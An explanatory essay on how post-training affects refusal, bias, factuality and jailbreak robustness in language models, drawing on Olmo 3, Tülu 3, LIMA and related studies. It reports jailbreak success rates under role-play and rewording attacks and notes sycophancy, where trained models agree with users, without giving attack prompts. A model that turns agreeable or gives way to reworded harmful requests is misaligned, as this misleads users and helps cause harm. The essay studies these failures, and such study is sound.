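# Why some trustworthiness properties respond to post-training more readily than others

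## What does post-training change, and how are the four properties measured?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first pretrain a base model to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training is all later training that shapes how the model answers. It turns the base model into a chatbot that follows instructions and declines some of them. Developers also rely on it to make models trustworthy, which involves at least four properties: refusing harmful requests, not endorsing stereotypes, getting facts right, and behaving as intended when someone tries to make the model do otherwise. These properties do not respond equally well to post-training.

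*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that is useful for seeing what post-training changes, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and a copy of the model from every stage of training. We can give four kinds of prompt to the chat model, Olmo 3 Instruct, in its version with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The first is a plainly worded harmful request. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave a standard set of these requests to the base model and the finished model. The base model gave real help with 39.0% of them, and the finished model with 3.9%.

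The BBQ benchmark tests whether a model endorses stereotypes. In some questions, the model reads a short text about two people from different social groups and must say which of them did something discreditable, though the text does not contain the answer. The correct answer is "unknown", and choosing the person who fits the stereotype is biased. In other questions, the text does contain the answer. The model's accuracy across both kinds was 74.3% after the first stage of post-training and 79.0% after the last.

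On PopQA, a set of short factual questions about people, places and works, many of them little known, the score fell from 16.5% to 14.1% over the same stages.

Finally, the harmful request again, but now an adversary has wrapped it in a role-play that tells the model its rules no longer apply. After the first stage the model refused 90.0% of these. By the end it refused 75.2%, even though its safety score on HarmBench, the source of the underlying requests, had risen from 87.7% to 94.9%. (Only the first prompt has a true before and after. The published scores for the other three start at the first post-trained checkpoint.)

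### The stages of training

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Pretraining adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. Ettinger and colleagues did this on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then added 100 billion tokens of more selective text and, for the 7B model, 50 billion tokens that included many long documents. For the larger 32B model, all the pretraining stages together took about 47 days and post-training took about 9, much of it spent on repeated trial runs.

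*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) gives the usual account, in which pretraining supplies language and world knowledge, and post-training adapts the model to follow instructions and behave helpfully. The superficial alignment hypothesis is the stronger claim that post-training only selects how existing knowledge is expressed. Post-training now typically consists of supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, and Olmo 3 both list the steps in this order.

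Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. In the notation of Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust*, lightly adapted, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the example answer from the dataset $D$, and $\pi_\phi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\phi$ gives to that answer. Training adjusts $\phi$ to reduce how unlikely the example answers are under the model, averaged over the dataset. Pretraining uses the same rule on different text. The rule doesn't weight tokens by importance, so it penalizes a wrong date no more than an equally unexpected synonym. Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT used about 2.15 million prompts and started from a model already trained on about 2.27 million reasoning examples.

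Preference training uses comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two answers they like better, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices with a score $r(x,y)$, and the language model then trains to produce answers that score well. The objective, which training now tries to make as large as possible, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\phi}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

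The reward model scores each answer the model writes, and training subtracts a penalty based on how much more likely the answer has become than it was under the SFT model. Averaged over answers, the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's probabilities differ from another's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for an answer that training has made ten times more likely is $0.1 \times \ln 10$, or about 0.23 units of reward, and the change is worthwhile only if it increases the reward by more than that.

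So what does the penalty hold in place? It holds the SFT model's spread of probability over answers. Solving for the best possible policy makes this concrete:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training reweights the answers the SFT model could already give, so an answer that starts with almost no probability needs an enormous reward to become likely. The penalty discourages departures from the SFT model, even where that model is wrong, and gives no special protection to truth or safety. It applies only to the prompts in $D$, so the formula does not constrain the model on kinds of prompts that never appear in training.

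Li and colleagues' full objective has one more term, which is meant to limit a side effect of RLHF by rewarding the model for still predicting pretraining text well. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that early RLHF lowered scores on some public language tests and that mixing in pretraining updates recovered part of the drop.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the same trade-off without a reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It takes a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, again measured against the SFT model. Preferences don't have to come from people. For many of Olmo 3's roughly 260,000 preference prompts, the preferred answer is simply the one written by a large model, and the rejected answer is the one written by a much smaller model.

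Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards replaces the learned score with a test. For a mathematics problem, Ettinger and colleagues' checker returns 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. For code it runs test cases, and for instructions such as a word limit it runs a small program that checks compliance. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes each answer more or less likely depending on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Open-ended chat has no such test, so another language model judges the answers. Ettinger and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty at this stage, leaving only the reward and the limits on each update to restrain the model. This allows larger changes, and they report that it did not destabilise training.

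### Scoring the four properties

| Property | Usual measure | 0% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Refusal rate on a set of harmful prompts | The model declined none | The model declined all |
| Bias | Rate of agreement with stereotyped statements | It agreed with none | It agreed with all |
| Factuality | Accuracy on closed-book questions (no search, no documents) | No answer was right | Every answer was right |
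| Adversarial robustness | Attack success rate | No attack worked | Every attack worked |

High scores are good for refusal and factuality and bad for the other two properties. Some authors reverse the scale. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, report one minus the attack success rate, so their 75.2% refusal under role-play attack means an attack success rate of 24.8%.

A refusal rate on harmful prompts means little without the rate on harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything would score 100%. In Ettinger and colleagues' comparisons, the 70B instruct model K2-V2 came close to this. It refused 100% of the role-play attacks and complied with only 5.7% of a set of harmless prompts written to look like attacks. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports both rates for Llama-3.1-8B. The base model refused 21% of harmful prompts and an SFT version refused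 99%, while both refused 1% of harmless ones.

Studies also measure refusal differently. Du and colleagues count stock phrases, such as an apology, at the start of the answer. Latif and colleagues instead have a language model judge whether the answer gives substantive help, and report an unsafe rate. The two measures can disagree, above all for base models, which may ramble or reply to a question with more questions, and so neither refuse nor help. Olmo's base model was "safe" on 61% of harmful requests in the weak sense that it gave no substantive help. People do not fully agree on what counts as a refusal either. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), two authors independently labelled 1,200 responses and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 on refusal, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A difference of a point or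 two between models scored by different methods is probably not worth interpreting.

Post-training also does not guarantee a high score. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), the released Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of a set of harmful prompts. The score depends a great deal on what the model's developers put in the training data.

To measure bias, Li and colleagues ask the model whether it agrees with 1,152 statements, which combine 24 demographic groups with 16 stereotypes in three wordings each. The score is the share of answers that amount to "yes", so "no" and "I'm not sure" count the same. This measures only the explicit bias a model shows when asked directly, and a model that scores zero could still favour one group when ranking job applicants. BBQ measures bias differently, and its score also falls when the model misreads the text.

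Closed-book accuracy depends on the question format. Li and colleagues' truthfulness test offers four or five options, so random guessing scores 20 to 25%, and a result near that range is as bad as one near zero on open questions. Whether the model can look things up matters even more. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Olmo 3 Instruct 7B got 3.3% right from memory and 79.2% with search tools. Plain accuracy also counts a wrong answer and an "I don't know" (abstention) as equal failures.

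### Average case and worst case

Refusal rate, stereotype agreement and factual accuracy are averages over a fixed list of prompts that nobody tuned against the model. Attack success rate is instead meant to measure how the model performs on the inputs it handles worst.

Write $h(x) = 1$ if the model helps with harmful request $x$ and 0 if it does not, and let $A$ be a set of rewordings an adversary can try. There are then three numbers one might report:

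- $\mathbb{E}_x[h(x)]$, the ordinary average on the original requests
- $\max_{a \in A} \mathbb{E}_x[h(a(x))]$, the rate under the single most effective rewording
- $\mathbb{E}_x[\max_{a \in A} h(a(x))]$, the share of requests for which at least one rewording works

The last is always at least as large as the one before it, because an adversary who can choose a rewording separately for each request does at least as well as one who must use the same rewording for all of them.

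Latif and colleagues measured the first two on the same models, using 20 styles of rewording. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, fulfilled 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% when they were reworded in the style that worked best against it. Someone who saw only the first figure would call the model fairly safe. The second figure is a lower bound on the worst case, since an adversary may think of another style, and adding attacks to $A$ can raise the worst case but never lower it. Low figures can also mislead, since a weak model may fail to help with an encoded request only because it could not decode it.

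Many published attack success rates, including Olmo 3's role-play figure, are averages over a set of known attacks. The Olmo 3 figure is a fair measure of how the model handles those attacks, but only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could do. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions people draw from comparing attack success rates do not follow, because the rates measure different things. For example, an attack that works 5% of the time on a single try works 92% of the time if the attacker gets fifty independent tries and needs one success. Two teams could therefore correctly report 5% and 92% for the same attack on the same model.

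### What "responsive" means

Three quantities describe how responsive a property is to post-training: the number of examples or training steps needed to get most of the improvement, the score at which improvement levels off, and how much of the improvement remains after later training for a different goal.

Olmo 3's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench, the harmful-request set behind the opening numbers, was 39.0% for the base model, 3.0% after SFT and 3.9% at the end of post-training, so 97.5% of the gain from SFT survived. Latif and colleagues found rates of 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8% on a second set, AILuminate, where 84% of the gain survived. Both the level and the survival therefore depend on the prompts, even for the same model and property.

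Whether a property survives further training can also depend on differences that don't show up in its score beforehand. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two versions of a model, one whose pretraining ended with web text and one whose pretraining ended with safety-related text. After SFT, their refusal rates were almost the same, at 89.5% for the web-text version and 88.2% for the safety-text version. Further training then reduced refusal less in the safety-text version.

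The number of examples needed is harder to determine from a finished model. About 110,000 of Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT prompts come from safety datasets, and the reasoning stage before it included about 90,000 more. That was enough, but a hundredth as many might have been enough too, and the only way to find out is to run experiments that vary the number. A fair comparison between properties also requires training that targets each of them. Olmo 3's SFT mix has three safety datasets and none devoted to recalling obscure facts, so the gap between its refusal scores and its PopQA score partly reflects the difference in training effort.

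## Do the properties really respond at different rates?

One way to equalise training effort is to train a model once, on one general-purpose dataset, and measure several properties before and after. Li and colleagues did this with four base models (Pythia at 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B). One property improved, one hardly changed and three got worse. Agreement with stereotypes, supposedly one of the easier properties to train, was among the three that got worse. These results don't fit the simple account in which behaviour trains easily and facts do not.

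### One dataset, five properties

Li and colleagues used about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's helpful-harmless collection, each containing a conversation and two possible replies, one marked as preferred. They first ran SFT on the preferred replies. From that checkpoint, they separately ran two kinds of preference training, DPO and RLHF. For RLHF they used its traditional reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). The reward model for PPO picked the preferred reply in 69% of held-out pairs, where chance would give 50%, so its scores were rather noisy.

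| Property | Test | Change from base model to end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising wrongdoing | Share of 983 immoral acts that the model failed to call wrong | 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) |
| Toxicity | Most toxic of five continuations of a provocative sentence | Almost none |
| Explicit bias | Agreement with 1,152 stereotyped statements | Under 0.4 to over 0.8 |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions | Down about 25% |
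| Privacy | Leaks of personal details that the prompt marked as private | Up about 12% |

(The last two changes are relative to the starting score, averaged over the four models and both methods.)

Toxicity changed little overall because two effects cancelled out. An automated detector gave a high toxicity score to 5.7% of the preferred replies and 8.6% of the rejected ones. Toxicity rose slightly during SFT, which imitates the preferred replies, including the toxic ones. It fell again during preference training, which contrasts each preferred reply with one that is usually worse.

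Li and colleagues suggest that bias got worse because the training made the models more agreeable. They measured bias by presenting a stereotype and asking whether the model agreed with it. Much of the dataset favors helpful replies, which tend to go along with whatever the user has said, so a model trained on them becomes more likely to answer "yes" (researchers call this sycophancy). If so, measured bias could have risen without any change in what the model associates with social groups. Most of the increase came during SFT, so on this account imitating agreeable replies was enough, without any reward for pleasing people. The explanation is still a conjecture. A direct test would add harmless or flattering statements, since an agreeable model should say "yes" to those more often as well.

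The same drift towards "yes" could also explain part of the one clear improvement. In the wrongdoing test, the model reads about an act and must say whether it is morally wrong. All 983 acts are wrong, so a model that always says "yes" would get a perfect score. Without innocent acts in the test, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from moral recognition. Measuring refusal only on harmful prompts has the same problem.

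Li and colleagues explain the privacy result similarly. The model receives someone's phone number with an instruction to keep it private, and then a request for the number. Training the model to comply with the user's latest request makes it less likely to follow the earlier instruction. Privacy worsened mostly because of preference training, whereas bias and truthfulness worsened mostly because of SFT.

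Li and colleagues also tried to trace these changes to individual training examples. They used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test item $z'$ would change if a training example $z$ counted for slightly more:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = -\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z).$$

Each gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ is the direction of change in the parameters $\theta$ that raises the loss fastest. If the two gradients point the same way, training on $z$ also lowers the loss on $z'$. The matrix $H$ corrects for the curvature of the training loss. It has a row and a column for every parameter, which makes it far too large to compute for a model with billions of them, so Li and colleagues used an approximation. Their test items came from the model's own answers before and after each stage of training. A high-scoring example therefore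 pushed the model in the direction it actually moved, whether good or bad.

This makes the agreeableness explanation more specific than attributing the change to the dataset as a whole. When Li and colleagues picked out conversations that looked harmful for a given property, the scores mostly matched their intuition. For truthfulness in Pythia-6.9B, a small number of examples accounted for most of the estimated effect of SFT, which suggests that removing a few could help. But the evidence is fairly weak. The scores for PPO describe the reward model rather than the language model, and agreement between the scores and the benchmark changes is partly built in, because the scores come from the answers that changed. Deleting the high-scoring examples and retraining would be a convincing test, and Li and colleagues propose this kind of deletion as a use for the method.

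I would not conclude from any of this that bias is unresponsive.

It changed more than any other property, but in the wrong direction, and DPO with other preference data has lowered explicit bias. How readily a property responds depends on the dataset as well as the property.

A set of experimental Olmo 3 models illustrates this well. The Allen Institute trained them by reinforcement learning straight from the 7B base model, with no SFT or preference training in between, and varied the training problems. Latif and colleagues found that training on precise instruction following reduced the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench from the base model's 39.0% to 10.3%. Training on code reduced it to 25.7% and on mathematics only to 35.1%, while training on general chat raised it to 55.7%. Safety was not the stated subject of any of these datasets. (Some of the lower rates may reflect useless answers, which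 also count as safe.)

Truthfulness can also improve with post-training. *OLMo* (2024), which describes the institute's first model, reports a TruthfulQA score of 31.6 for the base model, 41.2 after SFT and 52.0 after DPO. Toxic output on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, fell from 81.4% to 14.4% after SFT and 1.7% after DPO.

### Scores by stage in newer models

Li and colleagues' models are small and old, and modern post-training uses far more data, some of it written specifically for safety. Two more recent model families, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, have scores for each stage. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models at three sizes and published the data and recipe. The table below adds MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The Olmo rows are for the Instruct models, and all figures are percentages except the BBQ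 bias scores.

| Measure | Model | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench (lower is better) | Olmo 3 7B | 39.0 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Unsafe answers, AILuminate (lower is better) | Olmo 3 7B | 35.4 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| Average of six safety tests | Tülu 3 405B | – | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Refusal under role-play attack | Olmo 3 7B | – | 90.0 | 82.9 | 75.2 |
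| Refusal under role-play attack | Olmo 3.1 32B | – | 93.6 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| BBQ bias, answer not in the text (lower is better) | Olmo 3 7B | – | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| BBQ bias, answer not in the text (lower is better) | Olmo 3.1 32B | – | 8.6 | 11.0 | 9.2 |
| MMLU | Olmo 3 7B | 66.9 | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| MMLU | Olmo 3.1 32B | 76.2 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| MMLU | Tülu 3 405B | – | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
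| PopQA | Olmo 3 7B | – | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| PopQA | Olmo 3.1 32B | – | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| PopQA | Tülu 3 405B | – | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

The contrast between plain harmful requests and exam knowledge is large. SFT eliminated 92% of the 7B model's unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, while post-training as a whole eliminated about 7% of its errors on MMLU. The MMLU comparison is rough because Ettinger and colleagues tested the base model in a different format.

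After SFT, safety mostly stopped improving. Small changes here mean little, because when Latif and colleagues ran the same SFT checkpoint on SORRY-Bench a second time, the unsafe rate was 3.9% instead of 3.0%. The rise on AILuminate from 4.8% to 9.8% and the 7B model's decline under role-play attack are both too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

In all four Olmo 3 models with scores by stage (Instruct and Think, the version that reasons before answering, at both sizes), DPO raised the PopQA score by about four or five points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by between one and seven. These changes are too large to be noise, since repeated runs typically differ by a fraction of a point. It is more likely that training changed how readily the models produced facts they already contained than that they learned thousands of obscure facts and promptly forgot them.

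Comparing versions of the same base model that were post-trained differently gives better evidence than following one model through its stages. Lambert and colleagues' results allow this comparison because Meta released its own chat versions of Llama 3.1, and Nous Research made another version of the largest model, Hermes 3.

| Base model | Post-training by | PopQA | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|
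| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 20.2 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Allen Institute (Tülu 3) | 29.1 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 46.4 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Allen Institute (Tülu 3) | 46.5 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 52.9 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Nous Research (Hermes 3) | 54.2 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Allen Institute (Tülu 3) | 55.5 | 86.7 |

At 405B, the choice of post-training changed the safety average by 21 points and PopQA by less than 3. In the Tülu rows, by contrast, the base model's size affected PopQA greatly and safety very little. (The 405B models saw fewer worked examples in the PopQA prompt, so comparisons across sizes are approximate.) This is about the most direct published support for the premise. The 8B models are an exception, with a nine-point gap on PopQA, so post-training can at least affect how much of a small model's knowledge shows in its answers.

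There is also an exception for adversarial robustness. Ettinger and colleagues extended reinforcement learning on their 32B Think model from 750 steps to 2,300. Its refusal rate rose from 20.2% to 54.7% under role-play attack, and from 25.6% to 71.7% on WildJailbreak, another set of adversarial prompts. The training covered mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, so the reason for the gain isn't obvious. Meanwhile, the model's PopQA score fell by a point, its BBQ bias on questions without an answer in the text rose from 9.2 to 12.3, and its compliance with harmless prompts that resemble attacks fell from 99.7% to 92.3%. So robustness to known attacks can improve quickly, at least from a low starting point. However, both tests used fixed lists of prompts, and nobody adapted the attacks to the new model.

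### Safety scores that follow general capability

All of these comparisons assume that a benchmark measures the property in its name. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, covering things like mathematics, exam knowledge and common sense. They standardised the scores, put them in a matrix $B$ with one row per model, and found the direction $v$ along which the models differ most (the first principal component). Each model's capability score is then

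$$c_i = (Bv)_i,$$

a weighted sum of its 12 results. This single number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, which compares the models' rankings on the two. They oriented every benchmark so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
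| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral situations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Reasoning questions written to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| BBQ, answer in the text | Reading correctly despite a stereotype | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
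| GCG | Resisting optimised strings of tokens | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting role-play and similar prompts | −31.4% |
| BBQ, answer not in the text | Not guessing from a stereotype | −37.3% |
| TAP | Resisting prompts that another model refines | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

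For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. By that standard, TruthfulQA and ETHICS are capability benchmarks, although they are labeled as safety benchmarks. Li and colleagues took their truthfulness and wrongdoing tests from these two.

A benchmark like this can make post-training look effective when it isn't. Developers usually release a new model with better pretraining and new post-training at the same time, so alignment work can get credit for a rise in the truthfulness score when a larger model would have scored higher anyway. The problem can also arise within a single model, because post-training teaches it to follow the format of a test. The first OLMo model scored 28.3% on MMLU before SFT, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 47.3% afterwards. SFT probably made the model's existing knowledge easier to measure, rather than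 teaching it that much new material. Scores on any multiple-choice safety test could rise for the same reason.

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, provides an exact example. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. Let $c$ be the model's confidence in an answer and $p(c)$ the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. Then the score splits into two parts:

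$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p(c)-c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p(c)\,(1-p(c))\big].$$

Only the first part is calibration error. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is also perfectly calibrated, but its score is 0.09. Anyone looking only at the Brier score would wrongly report that calibration error had fallen by more than half. Across Ren and colleagues' chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error measured separately had a 20.1% correlation.

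Olmo 3 7B Instruct's overall accuracy on BBQ rose by nearly five points between SFT and the end of training. But on the half of the benchmark where the text doesn't contain the answer, its bias score fell only from 9.1 to 8.6, so much of the apparent progress on bias may be better reading comprehension.

The low correlations are harder to interpret. With 26 models, a correlation has to reach roughly 39% in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so most of the bias and jailbreak results are compatible with no relationship. A low correlation also shows only that scale alone has not fixed a property, not that post-training works on it. And the models date from 2024 or earlier. In Latif and colleagues' 2026 audit, far more capable commercial systems resisted reworded harmful requests better than small open ones did. Under the most effective style for each model, GPT-5.5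 fulfilled 26.1% of harmful requests and Claude Opus 4.8 58.5%, compared with 91.5% to 94.4% for three small instruct models. The commercial systems probably had much more safety training, and some also had filters outside the model, so the difference isn't evidence that capability itself makes models robust.

### Four candidate explanations

The premise holds in a narrower form. With suitable data, refusal of plain harmful requests improves quickly, while closed-book knowledge depends mostly on the base model. How readily bias and robustness respond depends heavily on the test and the training data. There are four main explanations for these differences, and more than one may be true.

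The surface explanation is that some properties only require changing how the model expresses itself. For example, a base model can already refuse, so training only has to make refusals more likely when they are appropriate.

According to the information explanation, properties differ in how much new content the model needs to learn. A rule about when to decline is short, but the model has to learn thousands of unrelated facts more or less one by one.

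The training-signal explanation concerns the grader, which can be a person, a reward model or a program. If the grader can't distinguish a true answer from a merely plausible one, or fairness from agreeableness, training will reward the wrong thing.

Finally, the worst-case explanation is that some properties have to hold on every input. Training can raise average performance by fixing common cases, but an adversary only needs to find one case that training missed.

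## Does post-training mostly change the surface of a model's behaviour?

Post-training's effect is largely superficial for refusing plainly harmful requests, but only partly so for mathematics. Its effect on factual accuracy is harder to judge, because scores on one of the main benchmarks depend partly on style.

The surface explanation grew out of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). The hypothesis is that pretraining supplies almost all of a model's knowledge, and post-training only teaches it which format to use when answering people. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough to turn a base model into a chatbot.

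### From a thousand examples to three

Zhou and colleagues tested this by running SFT on a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model with only 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. Most came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the team wrote 200 of the answers themselves in a uniform style. They used no preference training or reinforcement learning. Human judges then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with chatbots from April 2023 on 300 prompts. These included GPT-4 and DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The judges rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of prompts, and at least as good as DaVinci003's on 65%.

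Training a 7B model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve its ratings, but filtering the examples for quality raised them by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 example dialogues to the original 1,000 examples raised LIMA's share of excellent replies in multi-turn conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%.

Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples showed the model declining a request, in part or in full. LIMA still gave a safe answer to 80% of prompts in a small test of 30 sensitive prompts, though to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. However, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* that LIMA training raised Llama-2 7B's rate of harmful answers on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 66% to 84%. Thirteen refusals may have been too few for that model.

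In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined how post-training changes a model's choice of individual tokens. They had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the chat model's answer so far, then checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The exceptions were mostly words like "However", "Thank", "sorry" and "cannot". In an answer about a dog breed, the base model would also have chosen nearly all the tokens in the breed's name, weight and length.

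These percentages understate the change. At every position, the base model is continuing an answer that the chat model began, and an answer that opens with an apology will probably become a refusal whichever model continues it. The count also weights every token equally, although a single token can determine whether an answer is correct or whether it is a refusal.

Lin and colleagues then skipped training altogether and put the style in the prompt. Their prompt, URIAL, consists of general instructions and three example answers, 1,011 tokens in all. Language models rated the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including factuality and safety. The averages were:

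| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL prompt | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Safety improved most. Llama-2 7B's safety rating rose from 1.57 with a plain prompt to 4.29 with URIAL, and to 4.97 with five more examples, one of them about safety. Its factuality rating rose from 3.14 to 4.16, although the prompt contained no facts relevant to most of the questions. Either the style helped the model produce facts it had already learned, or the judge gave higher ratings because of the style.

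The result did not generalise well. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL on more base models and compared them with their official chat versions on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The chat versions scored higher in every case except Llama-2 70B and the first version of Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. The gap was largest on the second turn, possibly because URIAL's examples have only one turn. Lin and colleagues themselves thought coding and mathematics might still need training.

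The strong form of the hypothesis still has defenders. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that matched o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, after SFT on just 1,000 reasoning examples. The paper concludes that no amount of post-training can draw out a capability the model didn't acquire in pretraining.

### Retraining only the output matrix

LIMA and URIAL support the hypothesis indirectly by showing how little it takes to make a model behave like a chatbot. Chen and colleagues instead restricted where in the model the change could happen.

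Llama-2 7B turns the text so far, $x_t$, into a vector $h_t$ of 4,096 numbers, which its layers compute by combining information from all the earlier tokens. A final output matrix $W$ converts that vector into a score for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary:

$$h_t = f(x_t), \qquad \ell_t = W h_t.$$

Chen and colleagues froze the base model's layers $f$ and trained only an adjustment $\Delta W$ to the matrix. They gave the base model and the chat model the same text, and chose the adjustment that brought the base model's next-token probabilities closest to the chat model's:

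$$\min_{\Delta W} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(P_t^{\text{chat}} \,\big\|\, P_t^{\text{base}+\Delta W}\big).$$

The new matrix was trained to match the chat model's own output, so that it would add no knowledge from elsewhere. Only the frozen layers process the prompt and relate its parts, and the matrix can only choose different tokens based on the same vector. Chen and colleagues call whatever the matrix can capture superficial knowledge, and treat the remaining gap to the chat model as deeper.

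They tested the models on GSM8K (school-level maths word problems), ToxiGen, AdvBench and TruthfulQA. The table gives the share of answers of each kind.

| Llama-2 model | Maths, correct | Toxic | Harmful | TruthfulQA, true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 0.037 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 7B base with new output matrix | 0.140 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| 7B chat | 0.230 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
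| 13B base | 0.066 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 13B base with new output matrix | 0.226 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| 13B chat | 0.324 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

Measured rates of toxic and harmful answers fell to zero at both sizes, though AdvBench had 100 test requests, so the true rate there could still be as high as about 3%. On Mistral 7B, the new matrix reduced harmful answers from 92% to 12%, compared with 6% for the official chat version. None of the four tests measured how often the models refused harmless requests.

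In maths, the matrix recovered 53% of the chat model's gain at 7B and 62% at 13B, but only a quarter on Mistral. Two answers illustrate what was missing. One problem was to find the total cost of three kinds of pastry. The base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new matrix, it began "To find the total cost" and worked out each item correctly, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model wrote much the same but added correctly to get 694. In another problem, someone runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The modified model laid out its steps neatly but left out "three times a week" and answered 180 metres instead of 540.

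The layout of an answer is easy to transfer, and it improves accuracy because a model that writes out its steps has intermediate results to work from. The ability to add correctly and keep track of every condition in the problem is harder to transfer this way.

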